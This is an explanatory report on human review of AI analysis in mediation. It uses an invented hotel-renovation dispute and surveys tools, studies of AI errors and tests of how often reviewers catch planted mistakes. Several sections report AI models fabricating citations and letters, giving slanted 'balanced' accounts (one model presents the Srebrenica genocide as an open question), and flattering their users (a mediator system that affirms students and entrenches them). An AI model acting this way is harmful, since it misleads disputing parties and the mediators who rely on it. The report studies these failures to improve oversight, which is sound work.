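# Human oversight of AI analysis in high-stakes mediation and the risk of overreliance

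## What AI decision support does in mediation and what human review is for

In mediation, a neutral third party, the mediator, helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. Couples use it to divide a house, companies to end a contract dispute, and governments and armed groups to negotiate a ceasefire. The mediator has no power to impose a result. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, and one said, "The mediator's job is not to decide." An arbitrator does decide, by issuing an award that binds the parties.

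Both professions now use AI decision support, software that supplies analysis, options or drafts to a person who keeps the decision. Much of it runs on large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that are trained on text and produce text in reply to a request. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the output before it has effect. That person's role is easy to see in arbitration. The American Arbitration Association and its international division offer an "AI Arbitrator" which, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports, generates awards in one category of cases, subject to human review. In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator Keeps Humans in the Loop*, the association promises a human arbitrator in every case. The award remains a draft until that arbitrator approves it.

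Mediation has no such checkpoint. An AI summary of the dispute affects the talks as soon as the mediator reads it, because it shapes her first question. The mediator also makes only some of the decisions. She decides how to run the talks, while the parties decide whether to settle. Human reviewers therefore have to catch the AI's mistakes before they influence the conversation, and leave the decision about settling to the parties.

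### A case file on its way to a settlement

Counsel, parties and mediators all use AI tools, according to *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a Slaw column for Canadian lawyers. The column mentions briefs, litigation risk, settlement ranges and draft terms. An invented case shows where the tools' outputs enter a mediation. A builder finished renovating a hotel seven months late, and the owner is withholding the last $4 million. Each side sends the mediator a statement of its case, an expert report on the delay and a bundle of letters and site records, more than a thousand pages in all.

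The software first produces a summary and a chronology. Chuan Wee Meng, chief executive of the Singapore International Mediation Centre (SIMC), illustrates the appeal of its speed with a 1,107-page file that took 40 seconds (Chuan (2025), in *Use of data, technology, and artificial intelligence tools for enhanced accountability*). A person reading two pages a minute would need over nine hours. The software also uses the documents to produce a table of the parties' positions. The table might show, for example, that both sides agree on the original completion date but disagree on whether the owner's design changes moved it. Choosing the rows of that table partly sets the agenda, whether a person or the software chooses them.

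The next step is to estimate each side's BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is what a party can expect if the talks fail. Suppose the builder has a 60% chance of winning the full $4 million in court, and each side would spend $0.6 million on lawyers. The builder can expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.6 = $1.8 million from a trial, and the owner can expect to lose 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 = $3 million. Any payment between those two figures is better for both than a trial. If the builder instead relies on an AI estimate of 80%, while the owner still assumes 60%, the least the builder will accept rises to $2.6 million. The range in which a deal is possible shrinks from $1.2 million to $0.4 million, although nothing about the case has changed.

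Some mediators want this kind of output. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed a divorce mediator who hoped that AI could give overconfident parties the odds that she felt unable to give them herself. But another mediator described a case in which an AI tool suggested a settlement figure, the talks anchored on it, and progress stalled.

Software can also propose options, such as payment in stages or repairs in place of part of the cash. Jeffrey Seul, a mediator who lectures at Harvard Law School, uses LLMs this way in conflicts between parties with very different worldviews. At a session hosted by the Belfer Center, he described asking them to identify blind spots as well as options, and urged people to read the output critically. Finally, software can draft terms. One mediator interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues spends up to seven hours on a complex agreement, which makes a machine-written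 first draft appealing. But in *AI and Mediation*, a slide deck from the Singapore International Dispute Resolution Academy, McLaughlin asks whether presenting a machine-made settlement structure without material changes is still preparation or has become intervention.

### Three deployments

SIMC launched its Mediation AI Assistant, MAIA, in August 2024. SIMC's *Singapore International Mediation Centre celebrates a decade of growth, unveils AI-powered tool* (2024) lists what MAIA produces from the parties' documents: a chronology, the roles of the individuals, a table of common ground and differences, a summary, and a first draft of a settlement agreement for counsel to revise. A second version followed a year later, and SIMC's *Dialogue, Innovation, and Connection* (2025) adds possible interests, options and hurdles to the list. This is a significant step because the new outputs are analysis,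 and McLaughlin finds that the evidence supporting AI is mixed for analysis and strategy but strong for preparatory work.

MAIA works only from what the parties submit and does not search the web. McLaughlin adds that it does not intervene in sessions or assess emotions, though Chuan's slides describe it as giving mediators real-time support "as required". Their accounts of human checking also differ slightly. McLaughlin writes that professionals must check all outputs before use, while Chuan describes SIMC executives checking the annotations in MAIA's outputs "on a regular basis", after a pilot in which they checked every one and found 100% accuracy. That figure is SIMC's own and covers only what the tool wrote down. Checking annotations can confirm that an entry is right, but it is a poor way to find a letter that the tool should have recorded and didn't. One mediator's comment from the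 first 16 cases is more relevant to such omissions: "Useful but only after first reading all the materials". Another mediator found the suggested options pro forma.

The United Nations has also used AI to hear from people outside the negotiating room. In October 2020 its support mission in Libya, UNSMIL, held a two-hour online dialogue with about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30 to gather their views ahead of a youth track of the political talks. In January 2021 the mission's acting head, Stephanie Williams, held another with 1,000 people, over 70% of whom viewed the results of a recent preparatory meeting positively (UNSMIL, *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans*, 2021). IRCAI (2021), an AI research centre, links the UN's Libyan dialogues to the company Remesh. Wählisch and Kufus (2025) explain in *Leveraging AI in peace processes* that participants on Remesh's platform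 write answers in their own words and vote on one another's, and the software groups and summarises similar views.

Both men have run such dialogues themselves, and they admit that gaps in digital literacy can limit a mediator's ability to assess the outputs critically. Outsiders had even less information to judge by, because the published results were UNSMIL's own summary, as Zaptia (2021) pointed out in *Libyans fear obstructive status quo want elections end of transition support ceasefire*. A reviewer would have to go back to the raw answers to find out whether the software had merged a minority view into a larger group.

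In the third case, the AI drafted peace agreements for analysts, not negotiators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, loaded 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible Ukraine talks into a commercial platform. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes the method, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches relevant passages from a chosen set of documents and the LLM writes its answer from them. The team asked about past agreements, then about Ukraine, then about what might wreck a deal, and finally asked for three drafts.

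The drafts show why someone who knows the subject has to read them. The "minimalist" one requires Russian forces to withdraw from Ukraine, which is a major demand of Russia. The most ambitious proposes a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. The researchers noticed that some readers might find its terms unfavourable to Ukraine and asked for an alternative. They also caught a less obvious problem in the LLM's analysis, according to which peace agreements have put increasing weight on human rights over time. That fits the research on the first decade of the 2000s but misses the growing pessimism about such clauses since 2010, which a reader without that background would have had no reason to suspect.

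### Overreliance and its opposite

Overreliance is accepting a machine output that is wrong, or accepting one without the checking its risk calls for. If the mediator in the hotel case passes on the 80% estimate without opening either expert report, she has over-relied on the tool, even if 80% later proves about right. The opposite mistake is ignoring output that is correct. If the software correctly flags that the two experts count the delay from different start dates, and the mediator ignores the flag because the same tool misspelled a name that morning, she loses the most useful fact in the file. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, a standard work on the subject, call the two failures misuse and disuse. Any remedy for misuse can increase disuse, since a reviewer can avoid every machine error by rejecting everything.

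Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to give machine advice more weight than the evidence for it warrants. For example, a mediator remembers a 28-day notice period from the contract, sees 14 days in the software's table, and assumes she misremembered instead of opening the contract to check.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. For example, an AI summary might cite a nonexistent letter in which the owner accepted a later completion date, and the mediator might then open her private meeting with the owner by treating that date as agreed. An error of omission is missing something because the AI left it out. If the chronology omits a notice that closed the site for five weeks, the mediator may never ask who was responsible for the closure. This kind of error can be harder to catch, because a wrong entry is at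 least on the page for someone to question. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish similarly between incorrect and missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, and study what happens when either follows a period of good performance.

The invented letter is a hallucination: a statement, quotation or source that an AI system presents as fact but that has no basis. A table of positions that lists the builder's "unpaid invoice" beside the owner's "alleged defects" can favour the builder even if every word is accurate. This is framing bias: wording, ordering or selection that favours one party's account although no single statement is false. If the owner's lawyer asks a chatbot how strong his client's case is, the answer may reflect sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user.

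Divided attention probably explains overreliance better than carelessness does. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental work and concluded that people monitor an automated system less well when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with it for attention. They argue that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. In the hotel case, the mediator has an angry owner on the phone, a session to plan and a tidy chronology that has been right every time she looked, so checking it again seems like the task that can wait. The strength of the effect depends on the person, the situation and the automation together.

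The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, which is a problem for anyone who relies on professional experience as the safeguard. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and the bias affected teams as well as individuals. The review predates LLMs and concerns operators of automated and decision-support systems, not mediators reading prose, so the size of any effect does not carry over. The mechanism plausibly does, because a mediator's attention is at least as divided. If telling people to be careful is not enough, the alternative is to change the task. One family of such changes, called cognitive forcing, adds a step that makes people think for themselves before or while they see machine advice, such as writing down their own answer first.

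### Why mediation is a hard place to review

Most research on reviewers comes from other fields, such as medicine and law, where a reviewer can often find out whether she was right. A biopsy can confirm or refute the reading of a scan, and a lawyer can look up whether a cited judgment exists. A reviewer can check the dates, sums and quotations in the hotel file the same way, but she can't look up whether $2.4 million is a good settlement. Some broader aims of mediation also have no correct answer to check against. One mediator interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues counts a case as a success if the two people can go back to a pleasant or neutral relationship. Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), which came out of roundtables with mediators and technologists, argues that the aim in political conflicts may be to help the parties transform their relationship rather than to find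 an optimal answer.

Confidentiality limits who can catch the software's errors. Mediators often meet each side alone, and the builder may admit there that it will go bankrupt without payment by June. If the software records this incorrectly, the owner's team cannot correct it because they must never see the notes. Confidentiality can also make errors harder to investigate later. According to Chuan, SIMC deletes data, prompts and documents 15 minutes after processing (McLaughlin says after five minutes of inactivity). This protects the parties but leaves less material for working out how an error arose.

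Time is also short, especially when the mediator asks the software a question while two delegations wait in separate rooms. The attention account predicts that checking will be weakest under these conditions. Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect AI agents to add to the load, since mediators would have to oversee, defend and sometimes challenge them. They infer this from interviews and imagined designs and did not measure it.

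Mediation also has no appeal. A litigant who loses because of a judge's mistake can usually go to a higher court, but a party that signs a settlement based on a wrong figure has consented to it. Contract law offers only narrow ways out, such as fraud or certain kinds of mistake. The Singapore Convention on Mediation of 2019 made mediated settlements harder to escape across borders by strengthening their international enforcement. The remaining protection comes before signing, when lawyers or a court may still look at the text.

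Garcia Ayala and colleagues recount a school mediation between Central American and Armenian students in which a junior co-mediator chatted in Spanish slang with the first group and then began judging what the students said. The Armenian students withdrew and the mediation stalled, although the senior mediator stepped in to redirect the conversation. No software was involved, but a mediator who hands out a slanted AI-generated table of the parties' positions runs the same risk. Correcting the table an hour later would not restore a party's belief that she is neutral.

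Professional bodies still rely a good deal on the human reviewer. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026), written for British family mediators, calls human oversight critical and tells mediators to check outputs manually. The model statement in the Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) has the mediator promise the parties an independent assessment. Both documents give instructions, which Parasuraman and Manzey found insufficient to prevent automation bias.

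Judging whether and when adding a reviewer makes the result safer requires at least two numbers. The first is the catch rate, the share of errors in an output that the reviewer finds. The second is the number of false alarms, which are correct statements that the reviewer rejects as wrong. Real case files rarely come with a list of their errors, so testers measure the catch rate with seeded errors, known mistakes that they place in an output on purpose. Review with a low catch rate can be worse than no review if the parties and their lawyers stop reading the documents themselves because they were told that a professional had reviewed the summary.

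## The errors and biases to look for in machine analysis of a dispute

Different errors need different checks. A reviewer can expose a made-up letter by looking for it in the file, but that check will not reveal an omitted letter or slanted wording. The table sorts seven errors by how a reviewer would find them. The examples are fictional and come from the hotel dispute, a divorce and two conflicts between communities.

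| Error | The case | The machine's output | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The hotel file contains no letter of 3 March. | "In its letter of 3 March, the owner accepted the new date." | Look for the letter. |
| Omission | In an email, the builder's site manager admits ordering the wrong windows. | A chronology with no wrong entries and no mention of the email. | Read the original documents. |
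| Framing bias | Each parent missed two handovers of the children. | "The father failed to appear twice. The mother was twice unable to attend." | Swap the parties and reread. |
| Cultural or political default | Two clans settle grazing disputes through a joint council of elders. | "The parties should sign a contract and take any breach to court." | Ask someone who knows the place. |
| Sycophancy | The owner's lawyer asks for confirmation that the penalty clause is watertight. | "Yes, your position is very strong." | Ask again from the other side. |
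| False precision | Two experts disagree by four months about the delay. | "A fair settlement is $2.37 million." | Change one assumption and recalculate. |
| Advice without context | A village leader asks how to open talks with an armed group and gives no details. | "Start with a public meeting of both sides." | List what a mediator would have asked first. |

### Fabricated facts and sources

The best figures on fabrication come from law, where anyone with a database can check whether a judgment exists. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although they used retrieval-augmented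 generation and their makers had advertised them as avoiding the problem. The tests ran from March to May 2024, so the figures describe products more than two years old.

Some of the worst errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Californian decision for the view that a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building was unenforceable. The trial court had said so, but the cited decision reversed that ruling. A lawyer who only checked that the case existed would have missed the error. McLaughlin lists a related mistake, in which a tool confuses a party's argument with the court's ruling. Tools can easily make this mistake with mediation files, because the files consist largely of the parties' arguments. For example, a builder may claim that the owner's design changes caused the delay, and the tool's summary may report this as fact, with a correct page reference.

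Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured a narrower error, counting only citations that matched no real case or gave the wrong case name. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The error rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These percentages look much better than those of Magesh and colleagues but aren't directly comparable, because they are shares of citations, not of answers, and leave out real cases cited for points they don't support. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the few evaluations of legal AI measure different tasks, which makes it hard to identify a trend.

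Even a low rate of false citations adds up over a long document. If a document has 20 citations and each independently has a 1.23% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9877²⁰, or about 22%. If each has a 6.57% chance, the result is about 74%. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations into each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

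Reports of AI hallucinations in court matters are rising fast. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 such matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The rise is weak evidence about error rates, since more people also use the tools each year. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about an international expert report, describes hallucinations as less common than before. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) states that the reported court incidents came largely from consumer chatbots, not commercial legal platforms.

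A tool that works only from the parties' documents, as SIMC's MAIA does, has less opportunity to invent a precedent. Its typical errors would concern the documents themselves, and Magesh and colleagues say that document summaries call for a different test, which compares the output with the documents supplied. Liu and colleagues' five types of citation error apply easily to these summaries. A summary might cite a letter that does not exist, name the wrong letter, give the wrong page number, alter a quotation, or misstate what a real letter says. A search shows within seconds whether a letter exists, but someone has to read it to check whether the summary describes it correctly.

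### Omissions

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026), which deals with summaries of witnesses' sworn testimony, treats omissions and unsupported claims as the two errors that a human checker most needs help spotting.

Some omissions result from how software selects passages. Most retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question, as Magesh and colleagues explain, but resemblance is not the same as relevance. Suppose the site manager's email about the windows reads "they've sent the blue ones again". It may be the most important line in the hotel file, but it doesn't resemble a question about the causes of the delay, so the software may never pass it to the LLM.

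People also leave things out of summaries. McLaughlin cites a February 2025 test by Vals in which AI tools scored up to 77.2% on summarising legal documents, against 50.3% for lawyers. On that evidence, a mediator who replaces the machine's summary with a junior colleague's could end up with more gaps. But even the top-scoring tool missed nearly a quarter of the available marks, and a mediator cannot tell from the score whether the missing points were trivial or decisive.

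Omissions can also favour one side without any fault in the software. A builder who settles problems by phone leaves fewer documents than an owner with a law firm, so even a complete chronology of the documents would be mostly the owner's account. The mediator would have to ask the builder what was said on the phone, because reading every original document would not reveal it.

### Framing bias and false balance

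Asking a model for balance, the most common way to request fairness, can produce a slanted account of an armed conflict. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, each in 90 short conversations about conflicts such as those in Ukraine, Myanmar and South Sudan. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure. One such failure was presenting genocide denial as one side of a legitimate debate. Overall failure rates ranged from 6% to 47%. When users pressed for balance, with phrases such as "give me both sides", five of the nine configurations failed 80% to 100% of the time.

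In one conversation, the user asked Grok 4 for a summary that presented the Srebrenica genocide as an open question. The model removed the word "genocide" from the opening and offered it later as one perspective among others, although two international courts had confirmed that it was genocide. In another, a user who claimed to be preparing a needs assessment in Myanmar used an ethnic slur for the Rohingya. Grok 4 did not object and described their identity as "a point of contention".

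This result is a problem for mediators, who routinely ask for balance. However, neutral wording can be a deliberate choice in peace talks, where a delegation may walk out over a single word, and Kryshtal's rubric could count that choice as a failure. Neutral wording is riskier in a private briefing note. A mediator who asks for a balanced summary of two positions may get one that presents a court's finding as an opinion, and then enter the talks misinformed.

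The numbers warrant some caution because Claude Sonnet 4 judged the conversations and was also one of the models tested. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample without seeing the automated scores, and Kryshtal used their scores to calibrate the rubric. The design also implies that each model's failure rate under pressure is based on only 15 conversations, so the gap between 80% and 100% is three conversations.

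A divorce file rarely contains a court ruling on who was responsible for what, so Kryshtal's method cannot be applied directly. The reviewer can still check whether the summary describes the same conduct in the same words for both parents. In the table's example, the father "failed to appear" and the mother was "unable to attend". Swapping the names makes the difference obvious.

### Cultural and political defaults

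Models also favour certain answers when given little information about a case. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this in eight models with 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The scenarios mostly leave the countries blank, so researchers can fill in different names and compare the advice. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must choose between accepting the border and sending in troops. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All eight models treated some countries differently from others.

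The earlier version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models. When the choice was between force and no force, three of them recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used only scenarios that all five countries shared.

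Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices also depended on the number of options. It leaned towards escalation when it had two, but with three it mostly chose the middle one, a threat of force. A mediator may therefore get different advice from an LLM by offering it three proposals instead of two.

Jensen and colleagues stress that their scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures tendencies rather than mistakes. They tested the models only in English, and ran the commercial ones in December 2024. The findings about particular countries and the percentages may not hold for current models, and advising governments about force is quite different from advising mediators. The technique of changing only the names applies more readily to mediation, since a mediator can do the same in a dispute between a builder and an owner.

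McLaughlin summarises a 2024 study in which Tao and colleagues compared the values expressed by GPT models released between 2020 and 2024 with those of 107 countries. Without special instructions, every model was closest to the values of Western, English-speaking countries and furthest from those of African and Islamic countries. Telling the model which culture to answer for reduced the gap but did not close it. McLaughlin also cites work by Naous and colleagues, who found Western bias even in models trained only on Arabic.

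Later research complicates the idea that each model has one fixed set of values. *Faithful or evasive?* describes one study in which a single model's cultural scores shifted markedly with the language of the prompt, and another in which Chinese and American models did not divide neatly by country. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same message from a friend showing signs of mild depression, in Chinese or in English, and found that the language affected the answers. Two delegations that ask about the same draft agreement in their own languages could likewise receive different assessments.

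In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave models only the news available at each of 11 moments in the first days of the 2026 Middle East conflict. The models reasoned less reliably about ambiguous politics with many actors than about economics and logistics, and although peace mediators need help with both, they mostly need it with the politics.

### Sycophancy

A model that agrees with its user can make a party harder to settle with. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared software with professional mediators, which McLaughlin had noted no earlier study had done. In the study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes, 20 with a system built on GPT-4o and 18 with a human mediator.

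Both kinds of preparation raised the students' trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome. But 36.6% of the system's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators', and students often called the system "too positive". The students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 after conversations with the system and fell by 0.36 after conversations with a person. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign that the students were becoming entrenched, and the fall as a sign of flexibility. The study does not establish that the affirmation caused the difference, since the human mediators may have differed from the system in other ways.

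The software was better than the human mediators at working out what the students wanted. A separate module predicted the students' preferences with a root-mean-square error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the mediators. (This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more.) Software that accurately predicts a party's wishes can therefore still flatter that party, and a mediator who finds its notes accurate should still ask how the conversation affected the party.

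A critic module also approved or rejected each message before the student saw it. In the first study it rejected only 2.6%, since one friendly sentence is rarely objectionable and the critic did not track how many had come before. Bergen and Kraus then instructed the dialogue module to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask students how likely their hopes were to succeed. They also made the critic stricter, and it intervened on 22.2% of messages. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate.

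The rise in trust was no longer statistically significant in the second study, perhaps because users like to hear that they are right. The sample was small, and the researchers did not compare the two versions directly in one experiment. They also measured attitudes just after the conversation, not what happened in a negotiation. A student annoyed about the washing-up has less at stake than a parent in a custody dispute, so the effect may differ in size in family mediation, though the incentive to please the user seems likely to exist in both settings.

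Sycophancy can also mean accepting a false assumption. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may build its answer on a mistaken legal premise supplied by someone without a lawyer. The evidence is mixed. The research tools tested by Magesh and colleagues were most accurate on questions that contained a false premise, although one tool accepted a mistaken claim about a Supreme Court justice's vote. A specialised legal tool may correct a false premise from the owner's lawyer that a general chatbot would accept.

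### False precision

A precise settlement figure can carry almost no information. The $2.37 million in the table is an example. The two sides' legal costs cancel out, so the midpoint between what the builder can expect from a trial and what the owner can expect to lose is $4 million times the builder's chance of winning. Each percentage point of that chance moves the midpoint by $40,000, so a figure given to the nearest $10,000 implies an estimate of the odds that is accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

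Nobody knows the chance of winning precisely enough to justify a midpoint of exactly $2.37 million. If the two expert reports support any chance from 45% to 75%, the midpoint could lie anywhere from $1.8 million to $3 million. The arithmetic may be correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The reviewer has to ask what chance of winning the software assumed, and why.

A range can be falsely precise too. "$2.3 million to $2.5 million" looks more cautious than a single number, but it allows the odds to vary by only five percentage points. The instructions may also tilt the estimate. McLaughlin cites a study by Hasija and Castillo of 24,000 AI negotiation episodes, in which buyers came out 18.6% ahead of suppliers. They traced the gap to the different starting figures each role produced. They did not study mediation, but the result is a reason to ask whether someone requested the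 estimate for the builder, the owner or neither.

### Advice without questions

A mediator who hears that a village leader wants to talk to an armed group would first ask who controls the road, who has tried before and what the leader hopes to achieve. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on negotiation in fragile and conflict-affected states, tested whether LLMs do anything similar. Freeman and Bussemaker's *AI on the Frontline* (2025) put three requests for advice, drawn from IFIT's work in Syria, Sudan and Mexico, to six models on 26 June 2025. Two five-person teams of IFIT researchers graded the answers on ten dimensions, such as due diligence and disclosure of risks. The average score was 26.7 out of 100, and the pass mark was 50.

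The models scored lowest on asking questions. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports average scores of 0.18 out of 10 for basic due diligence on the context and 0.06 for due diligence on the user's goals. The models also frequently proposed high-risk actions without adequate warnings. IFIT then tried starting the prompt with a paragraph telling the models to follow basic conflict-resolution practice. ChatGPT's score rose from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek's from 20.7 to 50.3. The average gain was 17.3 points, but the other four models still failed.

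IFIT repeated the original test a year later. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1. No model passed, and only Gemini, the previous year's best, did worse than before.

| Model | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 | +22.2 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 | +19.7 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 | +9.4 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 | +10.9 |
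| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 | +6.9 |

These are the most direct tests of LLM advice on armed conflict, but the total scores are weaker evidence than they appear. IFIT's tests have no human baseline. A mediator who had to answer the same request in a single written message might also lose marks, so a score of 37 is hard to interpret. IFIT also wrote the requests, designed the rubric and supplied the graders, so the scores measure agreement with IFIT's view of good practice, not whether the advice would have worked.

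The two sources also describe the scale differently. The 2025 study gives a range of 0 to 10 for each dimension. The published dataset, IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025), gives 10 points for a "strong yes", 5 for a "yes", 0 for a "no" and −5 for a "strong no", so totals run from −50 to 100. The pass mark amounts to an average of "yes" in both versions. But 26.7 is about a quarter of the way up a scale that starts at 0 and just over halfway up one that starts at −50.

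Each model's score also rests on only three answers. A drop of one grade on one dimension of one answer lowers the score by about 1.7 points, so four or five such drops among the 30 grades would account for Gemini's fall. The first round used free-access versions, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. That was a sensible way to learn what a local peacemaker gets, but the results are a poor guide to what a well-funded mediation team gets from a paid product.

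The experiment with added instructions has two further problems. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) covers only the Syria and Mexico requests, while the original scores include Sudan. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Even if ChatGPT had scored zero on Sudan, its average on the other two would have been 37.2, still more than 22 points below 59.7. More seriously, IFIT drew the instructions from the same dimensions it then used to grade the answers, so a model instructed to ask about context, for example, will score well on that dimension.

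That may still be good enough for a user. In 2025, ChatGPT with the extra paragraph scored higher than any model without it did in 2026, which suggests that the models could ask useful questions but did not by default.

Commercial mediators usually give the software a full case file instead of a few sentences, so missing context should be less of a problem. But the file still lacks some of the most important facts. In the hotel case, the software could process every document and recommend payment in stages until December without accounting for whether the builder can survive past June.

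## How often human reviewers catch machine errors

No published experiment appears to have measured how often mediators catch errors in AI analysis. Researchers have mostly tested how well LLMs do the mediator's job. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, compared messages written by LLMs and people for 50 dispute scenarios. In blind ratings, the LLM's message scored as high as or higher than the human one in 84% of cases. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave people in a dispute an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator, and found that the AI reduced negative emotion more than the novices did.

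Some mediation software already depends on that kind of checking. *LLMediator* (2023) describes a platform on which GPT-4 drafts a message to the parties and the mediator edits it or sends it unchanged. The paper warns that mediators could come to rely on the draft to understand what the parties wrote, which is risky if the model hallucinates. This habit might form because, if about 84% of drafts are at least as good as a person's, mediators get a lot of practice at approving drafts and very little at spotting the worse ones.

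In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher who studies AI in schools complains that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it. Existing tests come mainly from emissions reporting, hiring, grading and medicine. In most of them, the researchers planted the errors or bias, so they knew what there was to find.

### Wrong figures next to their source

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, and had to accept or reject each figure. The table appeared on the same screen as the figure, with the rules for reading the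 table underneath. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. One table's figure was correct, but workers had to know two different ways of counting emissions from electricity to tell, and just 21% accepted it. Overall accuracy was 66% to 68%, while a worker who rejected all seven figures without looking would have scored 57%.

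The first two kinds of error resemble a wrong date in a chronology or a sum attributed to the wrong party. The third resembles a summary of the hotel dispute that correctly copies "40 days lost" from a site report, although the contract doesn't count days lost to bad weather. A mediator should be better than an online worker at catching this third kind, because contracts are part of her job. But she would have to find the clause in a thousand pages, while the workers had everything they needed on one screen.

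If a summary contains five errors and a reviewer has a 77% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, she will catch all five only 27% of the time.

Beck and colleagues also looked at which workers missed the errors. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who liked AI more accepted more wrong figures. The more sceptical half were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The workers who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts, so a team that picks reviewers without asking about their views should probably expect similar performance.

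Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10%, and they did no better than the rest. The bonus was so small that this result is weak evidence of what a mediator would do to protect her reputation.

Extra work did make a difference, though a less simple one than the paper's abstract suggests. Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical models. Whether the extra work is worse overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A mediator who wrongly doubts a date loses a few minutes checking it, but if she accepts a wrong date, it may end up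 in her opening question to the owner.

More encouragingly, making the first three figures all right or all wrong had no effect on how people handled the other seven. That seems to conflict with older research on complacency, in which people relax after a system has performed well. But three correct figures are a short track record compared with the months a mediator may spend using the same tool, and the researchers say the task may have been too brief for such effects to appear.

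### Slanted recommendations

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment cannot show whether the suggestions made people perform worse. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) included such a group in *No Thoughts Just AI*, and they tested something closer to framing bias.

The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. Participants read five résumés at a time and chose three people to interview. Four of the five applicants were equally qualified: two white men and two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and details such as "Asian Student Union Treasurer" signalled each applicant's race.

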